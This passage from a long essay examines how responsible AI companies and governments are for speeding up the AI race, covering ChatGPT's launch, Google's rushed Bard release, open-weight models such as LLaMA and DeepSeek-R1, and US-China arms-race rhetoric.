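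Google's managers could compare themselves to the men in the market who had a lit firework thrown onto their stalls. Advertising brought in more than 80% of the company's revenue, most of it depended on search, and people who get a direct answer from a chatbot have less reason to click on advertisements. But the men in the market had only a second or two to act. Google took sixteen weeks to release Bard, and in that time it held strategy meetings, tested the product and carried out a risk evaluation, so it had a choice, even if an unwelcome one.

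A person who makes a harm possible can be responsible for it even when someone else freely chose to cause it. In a 1948 case before the English Court of Appeal, a decorator had gone out for wallpaper and left his customer's house unlocked, although she had asked him to lock it. A thief walked in and took her jewellery. The thief acted freely, but the decorator had to pay for the loss because the reason for locking a door is to keep thieves out.

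So it matters whether OpenAI had a duty to guard against its rivals rushing. An ordinary company has no such duty. If Google had responded to a better spreadsheet by releasing a bad one, nobody would blame the maker of the better one. But OpenAI had taken on something like that duty in its 2018 charter, which expressed concern that the late stages of AGI development could become "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". OpenAI can reply that a chatbot in 2022 was nowhere near those stages. That reply is reasonable for GPT-3.5, but it fits less well with Brockman's recollection that when he first talked to GPT-4 that August, he felt the technology OpenAI had been dreaming of was now real.

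### Giving an occasion, provoking, and wanting a response

In the 1970s a Los Angeles radio station sent a disc jockey driving around the city to give cash to the first listener who reached him. Two teenagers raced each other along a highway at up to 80 miles an hour and forced another driver off the road, killing him. A jury held the station and one of the teenagers liable, and in 1975 the Supreme Court of California upheld the verdict against the station. The station had argued that any shop that advertised a sale would then be liable for customers who rushed to it. The court disagreed because the station had set up a scramble that only one person could win and had made it more exciting by broadcasting it live.

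Launching ChatGPT was more like advertising a sale. OpenAI gave its rivals an occasion to hurry, but it didn't offer them a prize for hurrying or call on them to respond. If giving rivals an occasion to hurry were enough for blame, every company with a successful product would be wronging its rivals' customers.

Ten weeks later, Nadella and Altman made statements that were closer to the broadcast. In an interview that TechCentral published, Nadella called the launch of the new Bing "the first day of a new race" and said that Google would "have to innovate". Fortune (2023) reported that he told The Verge he hoped Google would come out and show that it could dance, and that he added, "I want people to know that we made them dance". Altman said he would not feel great if he were "sitting on a lethargic search monopoly".

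Nadella thus wanted a response and claimed credit for it in advance, which makes it hard for him to argue that Google alone was responsible for it. He can still say that he wanted Google to innovate without being careless. But a man who challenges a friend to race home on public roads is to blame if there is a crash, even if he didn't want one, because he knew that racing made a crash more likely. How well this comparison fits depends on how dangerous a rushed chatbot was. In 2023 the likely harms were false answers and bad advice, and the larger danger was that companies would get used to rushing.

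Nadella's and Altman's taunts did not cause Google to declare its code red or announce Bard, because it had declared the code red seven weeks before they spoke and announced Bard the day before Microsoft's event. The taunts may have added to the pressure on Google before Bard opened in March, but losing $100 billion in a day must have added more. The remarks are better evidence of the two men's attitudes. Nadella later put his down to "exuberance", according to The Decoder's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella says he overhyped Bing chat for search* (2023). Altman's remark is more awkward, because OpenAI's founders had said they wanted to be a neutral group that collaborated widely, whereas Microsoft had never claimed to be anything but a competitor.

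### What Google and Microsoft chose

Pichai said at a conference in 2025 that he was excited when ChatGPT launched, "because I knew the window had shifted", according to The Hans India's *Sundar Pichai Admits Google Was Ready for ChatGPT but Moved Too Cautiously*. He does not describe himself as having been forced. He said Google had its own chatbot and would probably have launched it "a few months down the line". Goldman reports that he also said the chatbot still had many problems and that people would not have accepted such a product from Google at the time.

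Bard came out a few months after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. If Pichai is right, ChatGPT did more to lower the standard Google's chatbot had to meet than to change its release date. OpenAI had shown that the public would tolerate software that makes things up, so Google risked less by releasing something similar. Mallaby similarly concludes that "the incentives for gradualism crumbled" once consumers had embraced ChatGPT. Pichai had reason to prefer this account, since a chief executive would rather say he was excited than frightened, and reports from December 2022 describe a good deal of fear at Google.

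*Google's Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (Insurance Journal, 2023) gives detailed evidence that Google lowered its standards. It reprints a Bloomberg investigation based on internal documents and accounts from 18 current and former workers. Google's leaders decided in December 2022 that the public might forgive a product's shortcomings if the company called it an "experiment". Jen Gennai, who led AI governance, told reviewers that a fairness score of 80 or 85% might be enough for a launch, where they might otherwise have wanted 99%. One tester found that when asked how to land a plane, Bard regularly gave advice that would lead to a crash. In February an employee wrote, "Bard is worse than useless: please do not launch", in a message that nearly 7,000 colleagues saw. In March, according to people familiar with the matter, Gennai overruled her team's finding that Bard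 was not ready because it could cause harm. She said that a group of senior leaders had made the decision and required extra safeguards.

In some areas, such as child safety, Google still required a score of 100%. So Google still had a choice despite the pressure, and it could hold to a standard when it cared enough about it. Some of the decline also began before ChatGPT and had nothing to do with OpenAI. Google had pushed out the two leaders of its ethical AI team, Timnit Gebru in December 2020 and Margaret Mitchell in February 2021, and more than a dozen current and former employees called that a turning point.

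Some people at Google thought the company had done enough checks and that Bard was safer than its competitors. Others welcomed the pressure. A former product manager on Google's chatbots saw "some positive changes" in the code red. Before it, engineers had complained that they could hardly get access to the company's best models. Grant and Metz's reporting suggests that Google's old caution was partly bureaucracy and partly a wish to protect advertising. If so, some of what Google gave up in 2023 was not a safeguard.

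Microsoft put a new model into Bing within ten weeks of ChatGPT's launch, and Ngo recalls in *What just happened?* that the resulting chatbot produced "fairly unhinged outputs". Microsoft cannot justify this haste as self-defence, since nobody was threatening Bing, which had so few users that almost any upheaval in search would help it. It also gained little, because by October 2023 it had committed $13 billion to OpenAI and Bing was "still a bit player" (Fortune, 2023). Google's managers had therefore been more frightened than they needed to be, though they could not have known that in December 2022.

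None of this determines how much blame OpenAI deserves, because one party's fault need not reduce another's. The California jury held the station responsible for tempting the teenager to speed, and still held him responsible for choosing to do it.

### The lab that waited

Anthropic had trained the first version of its chatbot, Claude, by the summer of 2022 but kept it for safety research, partly because it feared that releasing it would speed up a race. Someone who discussed the policy at length with Dario Amodei that October came away believing that Anthropic would build models at the frontier but offer the public only second-best ones, and would wait for others to raise the standard. Anthropic released Claude on 14 March 2023, the same day OpenAI released GPT-4.

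This is the best evidence that OpenAI could have acted differently. Anthropic was younger and poorer, and it had at least as much reason to hurry, since it thought that AI comparable in impact to the industrial revolution might begin to arrive within a decade (*Core views on AI safety*, 2023). OpenAI also waited with GPT-4, spending about six months preparing it for release after training, and could have let it be the first model that most people used.

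In October 2023, Toner and her colleagues Andrew Imbrie and Owen Daniels compared the two companies' choices in the paper *Decoding Intentions*. The paper is about costly signals, which its publisher, Georgetown University's research centre CSET, defines as statements or actions for which the sender will suffer a loss if they back down. A company loses nothing by talking about safety, so outsiders learn little from such talk. The paper argued that by delaying Claude, Anthropic gave up something it could never get back, which showed that it was willing to avoid the "frantic corner-cutting" that ChatGPT's release seemed to have set off.

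Altman was angry and told colleagues that he had reprimanded Toner. He said the paper was dangerous to OpenAI while the Federal Trade Commission was investigating the company, and that any criticism from a director carried a lot of weight. Toner defended it as an academic study meant to help policymakers judge what companies and countries intend. Altman had a fair point about loyalty, since few companies would want a director to praise a competitor in print. But he objected to the damage the comparison might do to OpenAI and did not address whether it was correct.

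A better objection is that Anthropic's restraint was a poor signal in 2022, because hardly anybody could see it and the company explained it publicly only after it was over. If Mallaby's account is right, OpenAI rushed because it feared the one lab that had decided to hold back, and a public promise or a phone call between former colleagues might have prevented the rush. This also undermines the excuse that somebody else would have launched a chatbot anyway, which Ngo expects was the ChatGPT team's reasoning. He points out that the main candidates for "somebody else" also said they were motivated by safety and were using the same excuse, and he calls the launch "a colossal coordination failure" among them.

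Restraint by one company also achieved little. It delayed nothing once OpenAI had launched ChatGPT, and it left the consumer market to OpenAI. Critics say that Anthropic abandoned the policy of offering only second-best models when it released Claude 3 Opus in 2024, and that it did not admit the change. *ChatGPT Turns 4* (Kanchwala, 2026) summarises an essay that OpenAI published on ChatGPT's fourth anniversary. In the essay, OpenAI called for shared standards that would keep more cautious labs from falling behind. It also reported that it had paused the training of its most capable models in September, which put it at a real competitive disadvantage. In 2022, Anthropic had no such standards to protect it from OpenAI.

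### What the launch may have taught people

OpenAI has long argued that society should encounter AI gradually, starting with weak versions, so that people can adapt and developers can see what goes wrong. The launch of ChatGPT fits this argument quite well, because it ran on GPT-3.5, a weaker model than GPT-4, and people learned from it quickly. Within days, Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions, banned answers written by ChatGPT because they often looked right but were wrong. Testing ChatGPT with 200 paid users would not have prepared the site for those answers.

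The argument would be more convincing if OpenAI had treated the launch as an experiment. Safety staff who did not know that ChatGPT was out could hardly have been ready to learn from it, and fifteen weeks gave society little time to adapt before a much better model arrived. Gradual release also depends on what other companies do. If one lab's small release leads its rivals to make larger ones, the public may encounter AI less gradually than if the first lab had waited.

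In June 2023 Altman told an audience in New Delhi that he lost the most sleep over the hypothetical idea that OpenAI had already done "something really bad" by launching ChatGPT. He wondered whether the launch had involved something hard and complicated that the company had not understood. He was expressing doubt rather than admitting fault, and he seems to have been thinking more about the technology than about Google. A person can reasonably take a risk and still worry about it. But the doubt is hard to square with the cheerful tone of four months earlier, when the effect on a competitor was something to joke about.

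The last defence of the launch is that it made regulation possible. Google had largely withheld its own chatbot from the public, and that chatbot, LaMDA, was known mainly because an engineer claimed it was sentient. By January 2023 ChatGPT had an estimated 100 million monthly users, and by March 14% of American adults had tried it. That autumn President Biden ordered developers of the most powerful models to share their safety tests with the government, and Britain held the first international summit on AI safety. Neither seems likely to have happened so soon if companies had kept chatbots in their laboratories.

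Some of those gains did not last, because President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. Another common defence of the launch also limits how much credit OpenAI can take for raising public awareness. It holds that GPT-4 would have caused much the same alarm in March 2023, so ChatGPT moved AI timelines by only a few weeks. If so, GPT-4 would also have alerted the public in March, and ChatGPT brought that awareness forward by only a few weeks.

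## Open-weight releases and responsibility for equipping rivals

OpenAI kept ChatGPT on its own servers, so rivals could see what ChatGPT did but could not copy the model. A company that releases an open-weight model gives its rivals the model and can never take it back. It may therefore equip competitors it would never have chosen to help.

### How a free model can speed up or slow down a race

A newcomer who downloads an open-weight model can skip the most expensive stage of building one. Other labs can learn from the model and from any paper that comes with it, and unpaid outside programmers may improve it. The leading labs also have to hurry, because customers won't pay for a model that is no better than a free one.

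But free models also make being first less profitable. Suppose a leading lab earns $100 million a month from a new model until somebody gives away an equally good one. Being first is worth $2.4 billion if that takes two years but only $400 million if it takes four months, and fewer investors will fund the attempt at the lower figure. Askell and colleagues similarly noted that developers have less reason to hurry if latecomers can easily copy them.

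This argument has two weaknesses. A lab that can profit from a model for only four months has a reason to finish the next one within four months. The argument also assumes that developers race for money. Free copies of last year's models will not slow down a developer who thinks the first AGI will let its owner dominate the world.

### Altman's plan to discourage competitors

OpenAI's leaders once considered using a free model to keep competitors out. On 1 October 2022, two months before ChatGPT's launch, Altman emailed the board that he wanted to release a language model about as capable as GPT-3 that could run on consumer hardware. Willison (2026) quotes the email, which became public through the lawsuit between Musk and Altman. Altman wanted to release the model "before Stability or someone else does", referring to Stability AI, which had released a popular image generator that August.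 He thought this would discourage others from releasing similar models and make it "harder for new efforts to get funded".

His colleagues discussed the same aim. Heath writes in *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams* that Sutskever worried in a 2022 text that OpenAI was "not going far enough to really hurt stability". Mira Murati, another OpenAI executive, wanted to reach more developers, keep OpenAI's lead and reduce competition. But she objected to rushing out a model within weeks "at any cost" just because Stability might release a similar one.

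The quoted part of Altman's email does not mention safety, though someone who thinks new entrants make a race more dangerous might approve of discouraging them. But hurrying to release a model before a competitor does is itself a small race.

The plan might also have backfired. A free model discourages investors from paying for another model of the same quality, but it helps anyone who wants to start from that quality and go further. Similarly, if a baker responds to a planned second bakery by giving away plain loaves, nobody else in town can make money from plain bread, but anyone can open a sandwich shop without buying an oven.

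OpenAI released no open-weight language model until 2025, so the email is evidence about motives rather than the effects of a release. It shows that a company may consider giving a model away to weaken its rivals.

### LLaMA and Llama 2

Five months after Altman's email, on 24 February 2023, Meta announced LLaMA, which was close to what he had described. It came in sizes of up to 65 billion parameters, and Meta reported that the 13-billion version beat GPT-3 on most tests. Meta offered it only to approved researchers and organisations, but within days someone leaked it on the forum 4chan. According to Vice, as cited in Fortune (2023), it was the first proprietary AI model from a major technology firm to leak to the public. Meta said it would keep sharing its research.

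Outsiders soon built on LLaMA. In March, Stanford researchers spent less than $600 turning the smallest version into a chatbot called Alpaca. Most of the money went to 52,000 example answers from one of OpenAI's models. Two researchers who had worked on LLaMA left Meta and founded the French company Mistral with a researcher from DeepMind. Mistral raised €105 million in June, before it had a product. Investors were probably responding more to ChatGPT than to LLaMA, but a free model evidently did not deter them.

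In June 2023, US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, complaining that Meta's vetting and safeguards had apparently been minimal (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta, Warn of Misuse*, 2023). They added that Meta seemed not to have assessed the risks properly "despite the realistic potential for broad distribution, even if unauthorized" (quoted in Next TV, *Meta Artificial Intelligence Leak Draws Bipartisan Hill Concern*). They were worried about fraud and malware, not about a race.

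In R Street Institute's *Senate letter to Meta on LLaMA leak is a threat*, policy analyst Adam Thierer called open source an easy target. He said that officials find it hard to control and that companies with proprietary software would sometimes rather see it go away. Altman's email, which was still secret at the time, supports his second point.

On 18 July 2023, Meta released Llama 2 for almost anyone to use, including commercially. Companies with more than 700 million monthly users needed Meta's permission, which kept its largest competitors from using the model freely. Meta also prohibited military use and the use of Llama 2's answers to improve other companies' language models.

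Chinese developers used Meta's work. In November 2023, programmers noticed that a model from the Beijing startup 01.AI had essentially LLaMA's architecture with two components renamed, although 01.AI had trained the model itself. A year later, Reuters reported that researchers from three Chinese institutions, two of them under the army's Academy of Military Science, had adapted an early Llama model to gather intelligence and support military decisions. Meta replied that this use was unauthorised, and that one outdated model hardly mattered when China was investing more than a trillion dollars to overtake the United States.

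The first reply is weak, because Meta had no way to see who was running its models or to stop them. The second is better, because the military researchers had adapted a small model that they could have replaced with a Chinese one, and the leading Chinese labs were by then training their own large models. Llama probably saved Chinese developers time and experiments, but it is unlikely to have determined whether they could compete.

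### DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025 and let anyone use, change and sell it. Four months earlier, OpenAI had shown with o1 that a model could become much better at mathematics by reasoning at length before answering, but had kept its method secret. On a difficult mathematics contest for American school pupils, R1 got 79.8% of the problems right and o1 got 79.2%.

Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, explain how they did this. They took a base model, DeepSeek-V3, and gave it questions whose answers a program could check. The model produced 16 answers to each question, and the program rewarded the correct ones. Training then strengthened or weakened each answer according to its advantage A:

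A = (r − m) / d

Here r is the answer's reward, m is the average reward of the 16 answers and d is their standard deviation. If a correct answer earns 1 and only one of the 16 is correct, that answer has an advantage of about 3.9 and each of the others about −0.3, so a rare success strongly affects the model. The method needs less computation partly because it doesn't require a second large model to estimate how well the first is doing. It raised an early version's score on the mathematics contest from 15.6% to 77.9%.

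A later version of the paper, which appeared in Nature that September, put the cost of this stage at $294,000. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* adds that DeepSeek had spent about $6 million on the base model. Since anyone can download the base model, a newcomer could repeat the second stage for about 5% of the combined cost. (These figures leave out salaries and much of the earlier research.)

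Guo and colleagues also used about 800,000 training examples, most of which showed step-by-step reasoning, to improve six smaller models. Four were versions of Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba, and two were versions of Llama, from the American company Meta. So a Chinese lab improved American models and made the results available to everyone, including Americans.

R1 equipped labs that were ahead of DeepSeek as well as those behind it. Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, told Scientific American that almost all work in 2025 on reinforcement learning in language models might have been inspired by R1 in some way. Labs with more chips could apply R1's training method on a larger scale. But the Chinese company Moonshot presented a similar method at almost the same time, so the method would probably have spread soon even without DeepSeek.

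Investors briefly expected R1 to reduce spending on AI. On 27 January Nvidia, which makes most of the chips for AI, lost $589 billion in market value. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia loses $589 billion in market cap* describes this as probably the largest one-day loss for any company. R1 would have slowed the race if cheap models had made enormous data centres pointless, but the largest cloud companies increased their capital spending by 73% that year. Amodei had argued within days of the release that when training becomes cheaper, companies usually spend the savings on better models.

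American leaders responded to R1 by calling for more speed. President Trump called it a wake-up call for American industry, and others compared it to the Soviet launch of Sputnik. Altman said it was invigorating to have a new competitor and that OpenAI would bring some releases forward. He probably meant by days or weeks, but his statement is more direct evidence than accusers usually have that one company's release hastened another's.

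### OpenAI's open models and American dependence on Chinese ones

Shortly after R1 came out, Altman said that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" about releasing weights, though Willison also quotes him admitting that not all his colleagues agreed. In August 2025 OpenAI released two models called gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2 in 2019, but kept its best models closed. The smaller open model could run on a good laptop, much as Altman had proposed in 2022. OpenAI had postponed the release for more safety tests because, Altman explained, nobody could pull the weights back once they were out.

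These models did not stop American companies from adopting Chinese ones. In November 2026, the Republican chairmen of two House of Representatives committees published a joint report on the subject. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) summarises what the companies told the chairmen. Airbnb uses customised versions of Qwen to handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and to summarise about 250,000 support cases and calls. DoorDash, a food delivery company, has deployed 25 families of Chinese models and estimates that replacing one could take six months. Neither company has paid the Chinese developers.

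In the report, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and its partner committee warn that low prices now may lead to expensive dependence later. Some new licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its best models. Chinese industry experts quoted in Global Times' *US lawmakers' request for information from DoorDash* (2026) had already criticised the inquiry in August, saying it was politically driven and would raise costs for American companies and consumers.

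### Who learned from whom

The chairmen also argue that much of China's apparent progress comes from distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's answers. According to the House Homeland Security Committee, federal investigators found that major Chinese developers used fraudulent accounts and proxy networks to collect answers from American frontier models. In a joint advisory in September 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies of doing this on an industrial scale.

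*China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (Reuters, November 2026) reports that Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique. An American official said Washington saw it as the main reason China was catching up, while two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one of several factors.

Distillation is common in the United States. The Stanford researchers used it to make Alpaca, and Musk confirmed at the 2026 trial that his company xAI had used OpenAI's models to train its chatbot, Grok. American labs can therefore hardly object to distillation itself, though that does not excuse anyone who obtained the answers by fraud.

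The evidence about R1 partly favours DeepSeek. Its researchers deny that R1 learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. Lewis Tunstall, who reviewed the paper for Nature, could not be completely sure, but thought other labs' attempts to replicate R1 showed that its training method probably worked without such examples. But Guo and colleagues acknowledge that the base model was trained on web pages containing many answers from OpenAI's models, and may have learned from them indirectly. This evidence does not settle the accusations about later Chinese models.

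If the chairmen are right, American labs have been equipping their Chinese rivals without releasing any weights, because each better American model gives Chinese developers something better to copy. The labs are less responsible for this than they would be for an open release, because they forbid the copying and try to stop it. But once they know it happens, they can't treat a faster release as a pure gain over China.

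### What a provider has to answer for

If a company can foresee that competitors will use its model to move faster, and that some of them will be careless, is the company partly to blame for what they do?

Trusilo and Danks hold AI developers responsible for foreseeable uses of their systems. They reject the comparison with a hammer manufacturer, whom nobody blames for what people do with hammers. They recommend that developers monitor users, test what a system can do, and put a hidden watermark in its weights. The provider of a downloadable model usually cannot monitor its users, so it has to take most of its precautions before the release.

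However, Trusilo and Danks are writing about armed conflict. Helping a competitor is not wrong in itself, and scientists do it whenever they publish. A provider deserves blame for equipping rivals only if the help foreseeably made a dangerous race worse and the benefits were not large enough to justify it.

A provider needs to be more confident before releasing a model's weights, because it cannot take them back. If OpenAI discovers that a model on its own servers helps people build weapons, it can switch the model off, but Meta cannot recall Llama 2. Irreversibility matters more for crime than for racing, because a fraudster can keep using an old model for years, whereas nobody gains on the frontier labs in 2026 by running the original LLaMA. Rivals' lasting gains from an old release are mostly the methods they learned and the companies they founded, and publishing a paper is just as hard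 to undo.

Making a model available to everyone avoids favouring one competitor, but the provider then cannot exclude reckless ones. It also brings other labs closer to the leader, which Bostrom had warned would leave less time to pause for safety work. A provider that mainly wants to help scientists could give them access without publishing the weights, as Meta tried to do with LLaMA.

Open-weight releases have a real justification: small companies can use AI they could not otherwise afford, and outsiders can check a developer's claims. But most of these benefits don't depend on releasing the newest model. Airbnb could probably summarise support calls with a model that was six months older, while a competing lab would gain much less from that older model. So a provider who wants to offer these benefits without equipping rivals could wait until the frontier labs are well past a model before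 releasing its weights.

### A leak, a deliberate release and a release from behind

The LLaMA leak resembles the case of the decorator who left a customer's house unlocked. Meta had restricted access to keep the model out of the wrong hands, so it cannot put all the blame on the person who leaked it. Yet the leak probably did little to intensify the race, because Meta gave away the better Llama 2 less than five months later. Meta may deserve criticism for carelessness, but only a small share of the blame for the race.

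Meta wanted other people to build on Llama 2, so the fact that they chose to do so freely does little to excuse Meta. It could also foresee that some of them would be Chinese competitors who ignored its conditions for using the model. But OpenAI had released the much stronger GPT-4 four months earlier, so Llama 2 mainly helped companies well behind the frontier. OpenAI bears even less responsibility for equipping rivals with gpt-oss, because they could already download strong reasoning models from China when it was released in August 2025.

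A lab that is behind has more to gain from a free release, since it can hurt the leaders' sales without giving up a lead. DeepSeek can fairly say that R1 only matched the abilities of what OpenAI had already built, but OpenAI had not given away its method, and DeepSeek gave everyone one that worked. This helped to spread reasoning models and prompted OpenAI to hurry. DeepSeek's best defence is that Moonshot and others would soon have spread similar methods. That limits the harm its release did, but DeepSeek still played a part in it.

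The Chinese company Zhipu's release of an open-weight model in September 2026 is harder to defend. According to the House Homeland Security Committee, an American developer found that the model could build complete cyberattack tools without human help. It did this about as well as Mythos Preview, an American model that its developer had judged too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The committee adds that anyone can remove the Chinese model's safeguards with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing power.

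Zhipu's release should be judged by what other people could already download, even though Zhipu can say that it was only catching up. The American developer had deliberately withheld anything comparable from download, which gave software companies about five months to repair their products. Zhipu ended that period for everyone, much as Alexander had feared in 2015 that the least careful developer would set the pace.

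## Arms-race talk about the United States and China

In November 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. One of its members, Jacob Helberg, told Reuters that China was racing towards AGI. The commission's 793-page report mentioned AGI only a few times and gave no evidence for Helberg's claim.

If Congress had agreed at once, Chinese leaders would have seen the United States spend heavily on a technology that its backers expected to determine who ruled the world. They might well have started their own project, which would have made Helberg right.

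### How a false claim can become true

Arms-race framing, which describes AI development as a contest between nations that one side must win, can become what the sociologist Robert Merton in 1948 called a self-fulfilling prophecy. In his example, a rumour that a sound bank is about to fail makes its customers withdraw their money, and the bank fails. With AI, someone claims that a rival country is racing, and their own government believes it and speeds up. The rival cannot tell whether this is self-defence or a bid for dominance, so it speeds up too. The first government then takes the rival's haste as proof that the original claim was true.

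Cambridge researchers Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) gave an early warning about the risks of both talking about an AI race and running one in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*. They feared that people would cut corners on safety and governance, and that conflict would become more likely. They also looked for ways of describing AI that would encourage countries to work together. But they thought the race talk had some basis, since research groups were competing for scarce talent and China had just announced ambitious goals.

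By 2025 Ó hÉigeartaigh had become more critical. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens, Alfour and colleagues, 2025) quotes at length from his essay *The Most Dangerous Fiction*. He argued that the story of the United States and China racing to dominate the world had been "a fiction" from the start and largely still was. He reasoned that a race needs more than one competitor, and he saw little sign that China was trying to win. He said the companies racing to AGI were mostly American and racing each other.

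Ó hÉigeartaigh also worried that people within one government might support the same policies for different reasons. Some would want to reach superintelligence first, while others would think it was a fantasy but still want to stay ahead in an important but ordinary technology. A rival would find it hard to tell which group was in charge. He doubted that nuclear deterrence would have worked if leaders had disagreed so much about what a nuclear weapon could do.

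### Who promoted the framing

Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces American fears of losing to China to July 2017, when China's State Council published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. Since then, many influential Americans have used these fears to argue for policies they wanted.

| Date | Speaker | Claim | What the speaker wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Sam Altman, to US intelligence officials | China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" | Billions of dollars in government funding for OpenAI |
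| 2021 | The National Security Commission on AI, chaired by Eric Schmidt, formerly of Google | China's plans and progress "should concern all Americans" | Five times as much Pentagon spending on AI, and tighter export controls |
| 2023 | The investor Marc Andreessen | The greatest risk of AI is that China wins global dominance | Less regulation |
| June 2024 | Leopold Aschenbrenner, formerly of OpenAI, in "Situational Awareness" | "The free world's very survival will be at stake" | A trillion-dollar expansion of computing and energy capacity |
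| October 2024 | Dario Amodei | Democracies should scale up AI quickly and restrict their rivals' access to chips | Tighter export controls |
| January 2025 | Alexandr Wang of Scale AI, a defence contractor | "America Must Win the AI War" | A five-point plan to win it |
| July 2025 | The White House, in its AI Action Plan | The United States is in a race for "global dominance in AI" | Fewer rules, faster construction and wide use of American AI |

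Several of these speakers stood to gain. Scale AI had won a $249 million deal with the Pentagon in 2022, and Aschenbrenner founded a hedge fund shortly after publishing his essay. It invests mainly in energy companies, chips and data centres, and reportedly manages more than $1.5 billion. When the White House asked for comments on its plan, OpenAI sent a document that mentioned China more than 30 times and used competition with China to support every proposal, including looser copyright rules for training data.

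People also use the framing to argue both for and against selling advanced chips to China, so it does little to show which policy is right. At an event in September 2025, Amodei said that selling them was "mortgaging our future as a country", according to Axios' *Race with China divides AI leaders, policymakers* (2025). The chipmaker Nvidia has argued that America wins by sharing its technology with the world.

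These people have different races in mind, which causes some of the confusion. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) distinguishes between wanting a general technological lead over China, which was the dominant view in American politics, and urging a race to superintelligence. David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, described victory as a world that runs on American technology. That goal is closer to winning market share than to building AGI, and another White House adviser, Sriram Krishnan, called the idea of imminent AGI a harmful distraction. But a Chinese official who reads that America seeks "global dominance" has no reason to assume that it wants only market share.

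President Trump took credit for the AI race, which few people accused of starting a race have done. According to Babic and Wong (2026), he declared in July 2025 that America had started it and would win it. He presumably meant that Americans had led the way in AI.

### What China said and did

Chinese leaders do want to compete. The 2017 plan set out their aim of building a "first-mover advantage" in AI (quoted in a talk by Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2019, *AGI*). In April 2025, President Xi Jinping called on the country to "secure a competitive edge in AI" (Wong, 2025, *Beware the hubris of an AI narrative*). The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI.

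It is harder to tell whether the Chinese government has been racing to AGI. In 2017 the government was mainly pursuing industrial growth, and no public evidence has emerged of the secret project that Altman described. CNAS (2021) reports that in 2018 Michael Griffin, a senior Pentagon official, said of an AI arms race that "we're not yet in it", even though he wanted more money for AI.

ChatGPT's success made AGI seem closer to many people. But Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke reported in The Wire China in 2025 that most of Beijing's influential advisers doubted AGI was imminent and saw current methods as a promising but probably inadequate step towards it. The Chinese government promoted the use of AI across the economy through its AI+ programme, whose blueprint does not mention AGI. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang announced a plan for international AI governance that called for "global solidarity".

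China's five-year plan of March 2026 mentions general AI, but only to say that the country will explore paths to developing it. According to Transformer, the Chinese government had made no concerted effort to pool the country's computing power, as a serious state project would need to.

China has also invested much less than the United States. In early 2025 the state-owned Bank of China announced 1 trillion yuan, about $140 billion, for AI and robotics over five years. Four American companies now spend more than that on capital projects every quarter. By one estimate, American firms control about 70% of the world's AI computing power and Chinese firms about 10%. In November 2026, Epoch AI estimated in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* that the Horinger site, one of China's largest data centers, had about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, in Tennessee.

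These figures show that China would find it hard to win a race based on computing power, but it can still compete. Its models have stayed fairly close to American ones, and an analyst at the Lowy Institute says China is behind "but not by years". The historian Niall Ferguson (2026) sees a real race between the two superpowers and another between companies, and argues that only financial and physical limits constrain them.

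The evidence that China is not racing to AGI is also less varied than it looks. Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote *The Most Dangerous Fiction* and co-wrote both the article in The Wire China and the research behind Transformer's account. Others who doubt that China is racing, including Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, cite him. Public plans also cannot rule out a secret project, although one that needed a large share of China's scarce chips would be difficult to hide.

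Supporters of export controls can also reply that if China is not racing partly because it lacks chips, the controls that the Biden administration imposed in October 2022 may be one reason. In that case, the evidence from 2026 doesn't show that the warnings of 2021 were mistaken. Still, a shortage of chips cannot explain why China's plans put more emphasis on using AI in factories and offices than on AGI. Most likely, Beijing has wanted to lead in AI since 2017, some Chinese companies want AGI, and the state had not made AGI a national race by late 2026.

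Both governments also became more willing to talk. After a summit in September 2026, Washington announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for discussing AI incidents (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). In November Trump said that he and Xi had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails". He gave no details, according to *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026), and China said in its account that the two countries should keep AI under human control. The talks are some evidence against the assumption that China would never agree to limits, although countries can negotiate while racing, as both superpowers did in the Cold War. Neither side has yet tested that assumption by proposing limits that would also bind itself.

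### Whether racing makes rivals race

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing to AGI is a mistake even for a purely selfish country. They start from the prisoner's dilemma, in which a country does better by racing whatever its rival does, and change two of the payoffs. If both countries race, each gets 1 instead of 2, because haste makes a catastrophe more likely. A country that races alone gets 3 instead of 4, because it may not be able to turn its lead into dominance, for example if rivals steal its models or sabotage its data centres. If both hold back, each still gets 3, and a country that holds back alone still gets 0.

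A country now gains nothing by racing against a rival that holds back. But racing is still the better choice if there is any chance that the rival will race anyway, because the country then gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. The argument therefore also depends on the claim that holding back makes the rival less likely to race.

Let q be the probability that the rival races if we race, and p the probability that it races if we don't. Racing is then worth 3 − 2q on average, and holding back is worth 3 − 3p. Holding back is better if

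3 − 3p > 3 − 2q, so p < 2q/3

If China would respond to an American race by racing with a probability of 90%, the United States should hold back if that would reduce the probability to less than 60%. (Only the order of the payoffs matters, so the exact limit means little.)

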